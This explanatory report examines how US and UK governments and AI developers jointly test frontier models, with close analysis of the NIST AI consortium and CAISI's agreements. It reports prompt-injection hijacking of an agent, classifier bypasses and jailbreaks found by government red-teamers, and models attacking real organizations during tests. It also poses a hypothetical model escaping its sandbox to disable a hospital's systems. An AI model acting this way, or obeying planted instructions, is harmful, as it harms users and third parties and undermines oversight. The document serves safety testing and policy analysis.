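# Joint Government and Industry Testing of Frontier AI: Research Agreements, Federal Research Centers, Consortia and Information-Sharing Centers

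## Why testing is shared, and the legal forms it can take

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Pre-deployment testing examines such a model before its public release, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Testers want to find out whether the model could give serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon or break into a company's network, and whether it might do such damage unprompted. In the United States and Britain, companies and governments do much of this work together. American companies take part voluntarily, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so the kind of agreement they sign with the government matters a great deal.

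### What the testers do

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body in the government's science and technology department, described its testing methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before it took its present name in February 2025. Automated tests take the fewest resources. The model answers questions about a dangerous field, and a second model marks the answers against a rubric written by experts. In an agent evaluation, testers give the model tools and a task, often to break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden "flag" that proves it got in. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model or get around its safeguards.

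The slowest method is the human uplift study, which compares people who have the AI with people who have only existing tools. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes one from March 2026 by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley. One group of novices attempted biosecurity knowledge tasks with access to several frontier models, while a similar group had ordinary internet search. The gap between the groups' scores estimates what the AI adds. This is much closer to what people worry about than a quiz score is, and UK AISI itself warns against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

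The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a recent cyber test on a simulated company network in which the institute deliberately planted no way in. The institute designed its recent networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence agency. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra got through in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. All three models had their cyber safeguards switched off, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with them.

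Testers switch off a model's safeguards because refusals and filters block its abilities without removing them. Someone who steals the model or finds a new way past the filters could still use those abilities. A thorough tester therefore wants to test the model without safeguards, to see what it can do, and with them, to see how well they work. For the first test, the company has to hand over a version that it would never sell.

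Even a generous test can miss a dangerous ability, which evaluators call a false negative. Success shows that a model can do the task, but failure is inconclusive because the model may only have needed better prompting, extra training or different tools. UK AISI considered it an open question how far any test can draw out a model's full abilities, and thought the science too young for a test to certify a model as safe.

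### Why neither side can do it alone

Before a model is released, outsiders can test it only if the company that holds it lets them. After release they can test the public version, but by then any harm may have started, and the public version is poorly suited to study. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the public version's guardrails can hide the model's full capabilities and that usage limits can leave testers with too few runs for sound statistics.

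The company also knows where testers should look for weaknesses. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic reported giving US and UK government testers models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, the design of its safeguards, information about weaknesses it already knew of, and live scores from the classifiers that screen for misuse. The American testers worked at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The center began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026.

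Governments contribute knowledge of adversaries and their weapons. To judge whether a model's help matters, a tester needs to know where real weapon builders get stuck and what hostile hackers already manage without AI, and much of that is secret. A company can hire virologists and professional hackers, but hiring them doesn't give it access to intelligence reports or weapons design data. Sometimes the test questions are themselves sensitive, since a good list of what a bomb designer must find out would give some help to anyone trying to build a bomb. UK AISI accordingly draws its staff of roughly 100 from intelligence agencies as well as universities and tech companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In the US, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) provides for evaluators from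 across government and for testing in classified environments.

Governments can also act on test results in ways that companies can't. A developer that finds its own model dangerous can withhold it, but it can't make a competitor withhold an equally dangerous model. The Congressional Research Service noted that by July 2026 the US administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

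Private testing firms help because a company testing its own product has a stake in the result, but they cannot replace the government. A private tester still needs the model from the company and secret information from the government, so using one adds a third party to the sharing.

Governments and developers have somewhat different aims in joint testing. The AI Security Institute says its work with developers is meant to help governments understand the risks and to help leading developers make their systems more secure. One test usually serves both purposes. But when a test finds a problem, the developer would like time to fix it quietly, while officials or the public may have good reason to want to know at once.

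They also differ in strength. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access still depends on the developer's discretion and rarely begins more than a few weeks before launch. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which UK AISI and the private evaluator Apollo had for less than a week. In the AI Security Institute's early account, its lightest, fully automated round took one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and its deepest took several weeks of testing. The institute has probably become faster since then, but five days is too short to recruit two groups of novices, train them, run them through a set of tasks and analyse the results.

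### The forms an arrangement can take

The simplest arrangement is the government-run institute, which serves as the baseline for comparing the others. A ministry or department funds and directs it, and the institute's own staff do the testing. Companies sign agreements to supply their models. UK AISI and CAISSI both take this form. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* makes the American center responsible for making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations.

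A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is looser still. It is a written statement of how the parties intend to work together, usually with few or no enforceable duties. Any two organizations can sign one. Each normally pays for and directs its own part of the work, and either can easily withdraw. The British and American institutes based their joint testing on an MOU.

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is a contract under a 1986 US law that appears in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* as section 3710a. One or more federal laboratories sign it with one or more outside parties, such as companies or universities. Both sides contribute staff, equipment and facilities, and both do the work. The outside party may pay the laboratory, but the laboratory may not pay the outside party. The agreement specifies the research, which must fit the laboratory's mission, and the partners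 direct it jointly within those terms. Congress had commercial technology in mind, and much of the section concerns patents and licences. The form was not designed for finding out whether one partner's product is dangerous, which is a less comfortable shared goal than developing a better battery.

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a research organization that a university, nonprofit or industrial firm runs for a US agency under a long-term sponsoring agreement. The agency funds the center and oversees its use, and the operator's employees do the research. Several of the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons are FFRDCs. Under *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, a section of the federal contracting rules, a center gets access to more government and supplier data than an ordinary contractor does, and in return must stay free of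 organizational conflicts of interest. Defense contracting officers have worked from a revised text, the Department of Defense's *DoD RFO Deviation Part 35*, since February 2026. Organizations other than the sponsoring agency may also pay a center for specific work that the private sector does not offer.

In an industry consortium, competing companies do research or set practices together, with or without government members. The companies sign a membership agreement and usually pay dues. Their employees or the consortium's own staff do the work, generally under a board that the members choose. Antitrust law limits what rivals may agree on, though Congress eased the penalties for joint research in 1984. The main consortium in frontier AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* calls the industry body for frontier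 AI companies.

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) collects reports of threats and weaknesses from its members and passes them on, within the industry and to government. It mostly doesn't do any testing itself. Members join by agreement, typically pay fees and have a say in how the center runs. Its analysts sort the reports and send out warnings. An ISAC matters to testing because a weakness found in one company's model may well exist in other companies' models. A government can also do this job itself. An executive order of June 2026 directed US agencies to set up a clearinghouse for AI-related vulnerabilities and threats.

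These forms can be combined. A CRADA can have many parties, so an agency can create a consortium by having every member sign the same one. A laboratory that a contractor runs for the government can also sign a CRADA if its agency approves, and some of those laboratories are FFRDCs. An agency can also have an FFRDC run an information-sharing program, which makes sense when companies would rather not give raw data to a regulator or to each other. The name of an arrangement therefore doesn't fully determine its rules. For example, two consortia can have quite different rules about who sees a result because one is based on federal research contracts and the other on a private membership agreement.

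### Four questions for any arrangement

It is more useful to ask how an arrangement deals with the things people fight over.

**Intellectual property and confidentiality.** The parties to joint testing need to settle who owns the test questions, methods and results, and who may see them. Testing can expose companies' secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that a tester can work out a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to words, and that evaluators who serve several developers may carry know-how from one to another. Governments have to protect the classified knowledge used to write the questions. Under a CRADA, the laboratory may not disclose a partner's trade secrets. It may also withhold commercially sensitive joint results, normally for up to five years, from release under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records. This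 protects designs, but it might also hide an embarrassing test score, and an outsider could not easily tell which had been withheld.

Joint testing raises the question of who is liable if a test does harm. In August 2026, Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked "real people and organizations" during the UK AI Security Institute's tests. A victim could plausibly blame either the developer, which trained the model, or the tester, which ran it. Testers can lower the risk by simulating everything the model interacts with, as the institute did in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). A company that reports a flaw in its own product may also be creating evidence for a lawsuit against itself, which is why schemes for sharing threat data often come with some legal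 protection. If a tester finds nothing wrong with a model that later does damage, someone will ask whether the tester shares the blame.

**Independence of findings.** Testers are independent if they can choose what to test, reach an unwelcome result and publish it without the consent of the tested company or of a political superior. Protection from company pressure does not protect them from political pressure, or the reverse. A company can pressure testers by withholding access. In September 2026 Kelly, in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported a case in which the developer left the government testers out. A government can pressure testers through budgets, appointments and permission to publish. CAISSI had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, and two former officials said that the White House had asked its staff to report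 there informally, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). An FFRDC is better protected from industry than from government. Its conflict-of-interest rules keep industry at a distance, but it must fully disclose its affairs to its sponsoring agency and depends on that agency for money.

**Public trust.** Did people outside the arrangement believe the result, and did they have any reason to?

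That last question has two parts, whether people trust a test and whether the test deserves it. Trust can be measured with a survey or by seeing whether opponents in a dispute accept the same findings. Whether a test deserves trust depends on how long the testers had, how much access they had, how good their methods were and whether they were free to report what they found. Access can range from only putting questions to the model and reading its answers to inspecting its internal workings and retraining it, and a press release may describe tests at either extreme in the same reassuring words.

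The public may put too much trust in a weak test. Suppose a government institute gets a model for four days, runs its automated questions and finds nothing alarming, and headlines then call the model "government-tested". Most readers will think the test was much more thorough than it was. The public may also doubt a sound test. A team with security clearances could spend two months testing a model with full access, and afterwards be able to say only that the work took place. People who distrust the government would have no particular reason to change their minds, and it is hard to call them unreasonable.

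More access makes a test better even if the public never hears about it. But outsiders have grounds to trust the test only if they can see its methods, results or terms of access, or at least know that a reviewer with no stake in the matter has seen them. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, contrasts "institutional faith" with "verifiable evidence". American car safety relies heavily on verifiable evidence. Government researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public, according to ABC News. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service.

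Classified tests cannot be as open as crash tests, and test questions about weapons should not be published online. Outsiders have to judge the people who run these tests by their record, which in AI is only a few years long.

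## The NIST AI consortium and its standard research agreement

NIST has run a public-private AI consortium since early 2024, first as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and now as the NIST AI Consortium. Its members include the leading American developers, universities, banks, weapons makers, independent evaluators and the New York Public Library. In December 2023, NIST published the contract that members would have to sign, so outsiders can check who owns the results, who may see them and who pays if something goes wrong.

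NIST's founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), invited organizations to contribute expertise, data, products or models to "a new measurement science" for AI. NIST wanted agreed methods for measuring what a model can do and how dangerous it is, so that two laboratories running the same test would get comparable results. It received over 600 letters of interest by mid-January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). It launched the consortium that February with more than 200 members and counted more than 280 by June (NIST, 2024).

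### One contract for everyone

All the members that can legally sign a CRADA sign the same one. *A USAISI Workshop*, NIST's slides for the founding workshop, presents this as the normal way to build a NIST consortium. The slides give as an example a template that the agency's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published in August 2022. The AI agreement shares some wording with that template, so a clause that looks like a deliberate decision about AI may be one NIST already used for computer security products.

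Uniform terms prevented large developers from negotiating separate deals. They also limited what a developer could reasonably be expected to share, because few companies would hand over an unreleased model on the same terms that govern a trade association's comments on a draft.

Membership cost $1,000 a year, though NIST could have charged the big developers much more. If all 280 members paid, the fees would total $280,000 a year, which might pay for one or two employees but would cover little of a testing program. However, a small fee is good for independence, because an organization that depends on its members' dues has a reason to keep them happy. NIST could have lost any one member's fee with little effect on its budget.

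NIST also kept the final say over the working groups, where members were to do the research. Similarly, NIST's agreement for laboratories that test dietary supplements gives every member a seat on a steering committee but leaves the final decision to a NIST manager. Companies in the AI consortium could argue for an easier test but not adopt one by vote. This kept industry from controlling the work, but a new administration can still tell NIST to drop a subject.

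### Who may see the results

Articles 4.1 and 4.2 of the agreement deal with proprietary information and FOIA, and the ordinary law helps explain why they matter.

FOIA already exempts trade secrets and confidential business information that the government obtains from someone outside it. If a company describes its model's design to NIST in confidence, that description will usually qualify. But the exemption may not cover the score when a NIST scientist tests the model, because NIST produced the score itself. The five-year protection for CRADA results in the U.S. Code lets the laboratory's director withhold such a score if it would have counted as a trade secret or confidential business information had the company supplied it. Since 2021, agencies have been able to allow up to 30 years of protection for information, such as nuclear technology, that could take that long to bring to market.

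The director has a choice about this, so a partner that wants certainty needs a promise in the contract. In its dietary supplement agreement, NIST promises not to disclose confidential results about a member's materials for five years unless that member gives written permission. The AI consortium's agreement has no equivalent clause, so a developer whose model did badly in a consortium project would have had no contractual promise that NIST would keep the score confidential.

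NIST's other consortium contracts avoid most of the problem by excluding proprietary information. Under both the dietary supplement agreement and the NCCoE template, the parties agree not to exchange any. NIST similarly warned applicants to the AI consortium to leave such information out of their letters because it would not treat anything in them as confidential. That rule is sensible for a consortium of several hundred organizations, many of them competitors, but poorly suited to examining an unreleased model.

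Article 4.5 provides for joint publication after members have had 30 days to review the draft. This right to review is much weaker than a right to refuse publication. The dietary supplement agreement has the same 30-day review, so that members can check the draft for proprietary information. A member could also use the time to lobby for gentler wording. The supplement laboratories are identified by code instead of by name, so readers can learn that some of them measured badly without learning which. The AI agreement doesn't offer that anonymity.

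Article 4.6 then excludes national security results on specific models from the ordinary publication process. If consortium members had found that one company's model was unusually good at helping novices make a nerve agent, that finding would have been excluded. Publishing it would help a poisoner choose which model to use, but the exclusion also covers the results that the public has most reason to care about.

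### Why members gave up patents

Under an ordinary CRADA, the partner may keep title to anything its employee invents alone, and the government normally gets a free, nonexclusive license to use the invention for research or other government purposes. If a laboratory employee makes the invention, alone or with the partner, the laboratory must give the partner the option of an exclusive license in a field of use agreed on beforehand, and the government again keeps a free license. In exceptional circumstances, such as a health or safety need that the partner isn't meeting, the government can also make the partner license the invention to someone else. NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA)* (2009) describes essentially these terms as the agency's normal practice.

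These terms make sense for a company with a product to sell, because it gets a head start on competitors in return for its money and staff.

The AI consortium's members gave up this licensing option. Under article 5.1, inventions from the joint work go into the public domain, where anyone may use them. The law requires a laboratory to ensure that its partner has the option, so NIST can't simply leave it out. In the NCCoE template, which has the same clause, each member instead "affirmatively declines" the option. The government still takes a license to anything a member invents alone, which does no harm but seems unnecessary if anyone may use the invention.

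The best clue to the reasoning is in NIST's workshop slides, which describe the agency's consortia as partnerships for "pre-competitive" challenges, meaning problems that rivals all want solved before they start competing. A common measuring method is a clear example. If one developer patented the standard test for biological weapons knowledge, or held an exclusive license to it, competitors would have to pay to use it or use a different test, whose scores would not be comparable.

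The number of partners also creates a practical difficulty. When a CRADA has several partners, the statute requires the laboratory to offer them licensing rights that together equal what a single partner would have received. Dividing an exclusive license among even four companies takes a long negotiation, and dividing it among 280 organizations would be unworkable because the talks would continue well after the models in question were obsolete.

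Members probably didn't lose much from the clause, because the planned products were guidelines, benchmarks and test environments, and little of that earns patent royalties. The clause could still have discouraged some contributions. A firm with an unpublished method for drawing out a model's hidden abilities had reason to withhold it, because whatever the group invented while building on it would belong to everyone. NIST had already used the same clause for cybersecurity, so it isn't evidence that developers made a special sacrifice for AI safety.

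### Who pays if something goes wrong

Articles 7.2 and 7.8 deal with liability and favor the government. Members indemnify it, meaning they promise to cover its losses from claims connected with the work. The NCCoE template contains no such promise, so this part of the AI agreement was not copied from it.

The government's own liability depends on the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. In general, nobody can sue the United States without its consent. The Act gives that consent for harm that federal employees negligently cause while doing their jobs, roughly where a private employer would be liable. It doesn't allow punitive damages, and it has large exceptions for decisions that involve policy judgment and for the government's independent contractors.

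A model in a consortium test might escape its test environment and disable a hospital's computers. If a NIST employee had carelessly left a network connection open, the hospital could bring a claim against the United States. If the employee had followed an official policy that allowed the connection, the government would probably argue that the policy was a protected judgment. If a contractor had been running the test, the hospital would have to sue the contractor, and in the NCCoE template NIST expressly declines responsibility for its contractors' conduct. The hospital could also sue the developer. Because the hospital never signed the consortium agreement, nothing in the agreement limits its rights.

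The agreement bars the parties from recovering consequential damages from each other, meaning indirect losses such as missed sales. If a mistaken consortium report caused a developer's launch to fail, the developer could not recover the lost revenue from NIST. This protects testers, because the threat of a large lawsuit can discourage them from reporting unfavorable findings.

These terms suit writing guidelines together better than testing dangerous models. In such testing, a state university or a small nonprofit would be promising to protect the federal government while working with systems that a much richer company built.

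### What the consortium produced

In 2024 members worked in five groups, on generative AI risk management, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. They first met in person that December, at the University of Maryland. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* put the membership at more than 290 and described some of the work presented there. Members presented a template that organizations could use to report voluntarily on how they manage generative AI risks. Another group had studied how to evaluate whether a model helps with chemical or biological misuse, including the model's capabilities, the likely attackers and the test design. Others discussed the difficulty of protecting models against deliberate misuse.

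The committee's work is respectable, and the chemical and biological part addresses a hard problem. Evaluators who disagree about whether the attacker is a postgraduate with a laboratory or a teenager working in a kitchen will design different tests and reach different conclusions about the same model. The announcement describes findings and next steps but gives no scores for any model.

There is little other public evidence of the consortium's output. When it returned to the news in May 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. That slightly overstates the lack of disclosure, given the plenary announcement, but the founding notice had promised "open and transparent" work.

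NIST's publications on AI testing in those years also can't all be credited to the consortium. In July 2024 the agency released draft guidelines on managing the misuse of powerful models, a subject close to the consortium's, but it credited the Generative AI Public Working Group, formed in 2023, with supporting that work. Consortium members may well have contributed too, but NIST hasn't published enough for an outsider to tell.

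### The relaunch of 2026

The new administration changed the consortium's direction before renaming it. Smith (2025) reported in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* that by April 2025 NIST had removed "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. The founding notice had listed all three. In December 2024, NIST said it expected to take new applications during 2025. It reopened applications on May 29, 2026.

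On that day NIST renamed the body the NIST AI Consortium and broadened its aims to include AI-enabled science and the promotion of American AI systems. Some of the earlier work continued. A Federal Register notice from NIST (2026) cited the president's 2025 order on removing barriers to American AI leadership and the administration's AI Action Plan. The notice referred simply to the development and use of AI, whereas the founding notice had used the phrase "safe and trustworthy AI."

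Six task groups replaced the five working groups, and red-teaming no longer has its own group. One group writes "zero drafts," early versions of testing standards that private standards bodies can take up. Another develops templates for documenting datasets, models and tests. A third looks for gaps in the science of evaluation, and a fourth builds tools for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. A group called BENGAL works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks on language models, so that intelligence analysts can use such models with confidence. NIST also restarted the group on chemical and biological security.

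Existing members had to sign an amendment to stay. The member list that NIST updated on October 20, 2026 has about 190 entries, roughly a third fewer than the consortium had in late 2024. It includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI company, as well as independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. The Allen Institute for AI, Bank of America, Booz Allen Hamilton and BP were on the original list from NIST (2024) but are not on the new one. NIST hasn't explained the drop. Some organizations may have objected to the new terms, while others may have lost interest or not yet completed the paperwork.

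The amendment also restricts what members can say about the consortium. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, says their public statements about it may not go beyond one approved text, which states that the member is collaborating with NIST on measurement science, that NIST "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium," and that NIST endorses no product. Members may repost NIST's own announcements. They must send drafts of outside pieces, such as op-eds, to NIST for its press office to review and clear. NIST warns that it will act against members who go further.

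Some control over the use of NIST's name is normal, since a company could otherwise present its attendance at a meeting as government approval. The NCCoE template requires members to get approval before using NIST's name in an advertisement or on a product, but it gives them a short text they can use freely and lets them refer to published NIST reports. The 2026 rule goes much further and covers members' public statements about the consortium. For example, a university member that thought a task group had weakened a biological security test under pressure from developers could not say so publicly without first asking NIST, which runs the group. METR and the other evaluators can presumably still publish research they do on their own. But members are the people best placed to tell the public whether the consortium's methods are sound, and NIST can now stop them from doing so.

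The same FAQs listed August 2026 as the expected time for activities to "resume in earnest." This suggests a long lull, during which AI models improved greatly.

### Whether it ever tested models

Officials gave some reason to expect that the consortium would test models. In its founding notice, NIST mentioned evaluating "test systems and prototypes" and asked members to bring models. At the launch, NIST called the consortium the "largest collection of test and evaluation teams" yet established. The Department of Energy (2024) and the Commerce Department wrote in a memorandum that the institute and its consortium existed "to build a capability to perform direct evaluations of advanced AI models." The exclusion in article 4.6, which covers national security results on specific models, also suggests that its drafters thought such results might exist.

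Article 7.5 is evidence for the other side. It requires members' public descriptions of the collaboration to include the sentence that NIST does not evaluate commercial products. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same sentence is in the NCCoE template, where it stops makers of security software from claiming that NIST has approved their products. It also leaves some room for research on prototypes, which are not yet on sale. The sentence alone can't settle what the consortium did.

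NIST used a separate contract when it wanted to try out tests on companies' models. Its ARIA program (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) works under NIST's *Data Transfer Agreement*, which rests on the agency's general research powers and does not invoke the CRADA statute. A company keeps its model on its own servers and gives NIST access. People then chat with the model through a NIST interface, and trained assessors judge the conversations. NIST checks whether the model works as its maker claims, has red-teamers try to make it misbehave, and observes ordinary users. The pilot uses low-stakes scenarios called TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Path Finder.

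In some respects ARIA's testers are freer than the consortium's. NIST may publish the results and its own analysis at its discretion, and the contract gives the company no 30-day review. A company can withdraw on 30 days' notice, but NIST may keep using the responses it has already collected, so a company can't suppress poor results by withdrawing. The company also doesn't have to indemnify the government. ARIA is less open than the consortium about companies' names. The agreement allows a company to identify itself as the source of its model's responses in a NIST publication, which implies that NIST would not normally name it.

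In return for this freedom, the agreement rules out testing for "operational, oversight, reporting, or certification purposes," and the company may not suggest that the government endorses its product. An ARIA score therefore can't serve as a certification or as a basis for government action. Companies are more willing to submit a model when a failure can't be held against them, and NIST learns which tests work, but the testing provides little information about whether a particular model is safe to release.

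ARIA shows that NIST could test commercial models, and that it did so outside the consortium's contract. One of the new task groups is developing a tool kit for ARIA, which is again work on methods. In July 2026 NIST announced a further program, the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Two days later NIST posted the FAQs that tell consortium members to say NIST does not evaluate commercial products in the consortium.

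The consortium was almost certainly a place for agreeing on methods, not a practical means of testing frontier models. Its founders allowed for the possibility of testing, and nothing in the CRADA statute forbids it. But there is no published consortium result on any named model, and the terms gave developers little reason to bring an unreleased one. Members might have run a few tests privately, since NIST has published so little about their work, but it is hard to see why a developer would have chosen to do so once a more private option existed. In August 2024 NIST (2024) announced separate agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and by March 2026 NIST (2026) said it used voluntary agreements with individual developers to get pre-release access for national security tests.

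## The US testing center's agreements with five AI developers

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have each agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. According to NIST, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations under these agreements by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased. The public has seen the results of only a few, and the center has now stopped publishing them.

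### How the agreements came about

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The institute signed its first two agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* outlined the terms. The institute would get each company's major new models before and after their release, work with the company on ways to measure and reduce the risks, and suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart.

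The companies had their own reasons to sign. California was close to enacting SB 1047, a bill that set safety rules for large AI models and penalties for violations, whereas a company that breaks a voluntary agreement with NIST faces no penalty. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was "important that this happens at the national level," which TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* interpreted as a dig at SB 1047. California's governor vetoed the bill a month later.

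President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the institute remained. In June 2025 the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Many people expected the renamed center to shift from safety to speeding up American AI, but it kept testing models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also made it the industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI.

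On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then Anthropic's Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, had alarmed officials across the government, and the White House was reportedly considering some form of review for AI models before their release.

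The announcement disappeared within a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that its address first showed an error message and later redirected to the center's home page. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) cites a source who said the center's staff were told to take the page down and given no explanation. The White House and the Commerce Department would not say on the record why it was gone or whether the program was still running. Another source described a struggle over whether testing belonged in the civilian Commerce Department or with the national security agencies. That dispute may explain the deletion, but nobody has confirmed it.

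The center got its present name later in 2026. The president prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence," and the new name uses his term.

### What kind of agreements they are

NIST called the 2024 agreements memoranda of understanding (MOUs). In May 2026 a spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*) that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI "reflect updated MOUs," so those two have kept the same form. NIST's announcement refers to the other three only as "agreements." They are probably MOUs too, since NIST says they build on the earlier partnerships, but the center also uses cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), and the announcement does not rule those out.

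NIST did not release the text of the agreements with either announcement, and apparently none of the five is public. This is much less openness than with the consortium, whose contract anyone could read before any member signed it. Outsiders know who signed the agreements, roughly what the testing covers and that classified work is allowed. They have to infer the rest from ordinary law.

That law protects a company's secrets fairly well even if the agreement doesn't mention them. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime, and the FOIA exemption for business information applies. The center's test scores are less protected. If the agreements are MOUs without an underlying CRADA, the five-year protection for CRADA results doesn't apply, and NIST would need another exemption, such as the one for classified information, to withhold a score.

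A FOIA request for the agreements might not succeed. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in November 2026 the administration declined to produce key documents about a separate voluntary testing framework. The administration had reached an agreement over those records in September with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them.

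Ownership is less clear. The developers almost certainly keep their models, since none of them would have signed otherwise. Tests that NIST staff write alone have no copyright in the United States, because federal employees write them as part of their jobs, but NIST can still keep the questions secret. Ownership of jointly written tests is harder to determine. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says that the company's agreement includes developing shared datasets and methods for adversarial testing, which looks for unexpected behavior and ways to misuse a model. If Microsoft's engineers write half of a dataset, the agreement ought to specify whether the center may use it on Google's models and whether Microsoft may train on it, but only the parties know whether it does.

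The liability terms are equally unclear. The consortium's members promised to cover the government's losses, and each developer may or may not have done the same. The five agreements may also differ from one another, because NIST offered the consortium's members a standard contract but did not offer one to these companies.

### How an evaluation runs

An evaluation starts when the developer gives the center access to a model. NIST says that developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, but it doesn't say whether the center runs those versions on its own machines or connects to the company's. The choice matters for classified work because testers can't enter classified questions on a commercial server. The model would have to run on computers approved for classified information, and the developer would have to let its most valuable property leave its control.

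The center then brings in experts from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it created in November 2024 and convenes. The first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, and included the National Security Agency (NSA) and ten national laboratories. Evaluators from across the government can take part in tests, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. This gives a small office access to people who know about weapons, disease and foreign hackers, but the quality of a test depends partly on whom the other agencies can spare.

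After testing, the center tells the developer what it found, and the developer decides what to change. In the clearest public example, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) announced that the center, working with UK AISI, had found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems and that the companies had made improvements as a result. It cites the companies' blog posts for details.

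OpenAI's post was about ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and operates a computer on a user's behalf. The government testers found two flaws that seemed harmless on their own because other protections kept attackers from exploiting them. The testers got past those protections by hijacking the agent, which means planting instructions in material it reads. An attacker who combined these steps could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

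The government testers working with Anthropic attacked its misuse classifiers. Anthropic patched most of the weaknesses they found, but one way past the safeguards was serious enough that the company restructured them instead.

These are good results for a voluntary scheme, since outside testers found real vulnerabilities and the companies fixed them quickly. But these findings were the easiest kind for a company to accept, because a specific bug can be fixed and a developer looks responsible when it publishes the story afterwards. A finding that a model is too capable to release safely couldn't be fixed in a day, and nothing in the public description of the agreements would oblige a developer to act on it.

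The last step, publication, is optional. The center can publish a report, leave it to the company, or say nothing.

### What the published tests found

In November 2024 the American and British institutes published their first joint evaluation, according to a timeline in the EA Crux Project's *US AISI*. They tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for its abilities in biology, hacking and software development and for the strength of its safeguards. In the American hacking test, the model solved 32.5% of 40 publicly available challenges, while the best of the older comparison models solved 35%. The American team also tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In most cases the model gave answers that its safeguards should have blocked.

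A second joint report, on OpenAI's o1, followed in December. The model solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, including three cryptography problems that none of the comparison models had solved.

The percentages are imprecise because there were only 40 challenges, each worth 2.5 points. Claude trailed the best comparison model by one challenge, which is not a meaningful difference. OpenAI's o1 led that same model by four, which suggests a real difference but doesn't establish one. The challenges were public, so a model might have seen some of the solutions in training. Both scores are far below what current models can do.

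Still, the reports gave the number of challenges, the comparison models and an unflattering result about safeguards, all under the institutes' own names, so an outsider could argue with them. But both reports came out after the models did, too late to inform anyone's decision about using the models at launch.

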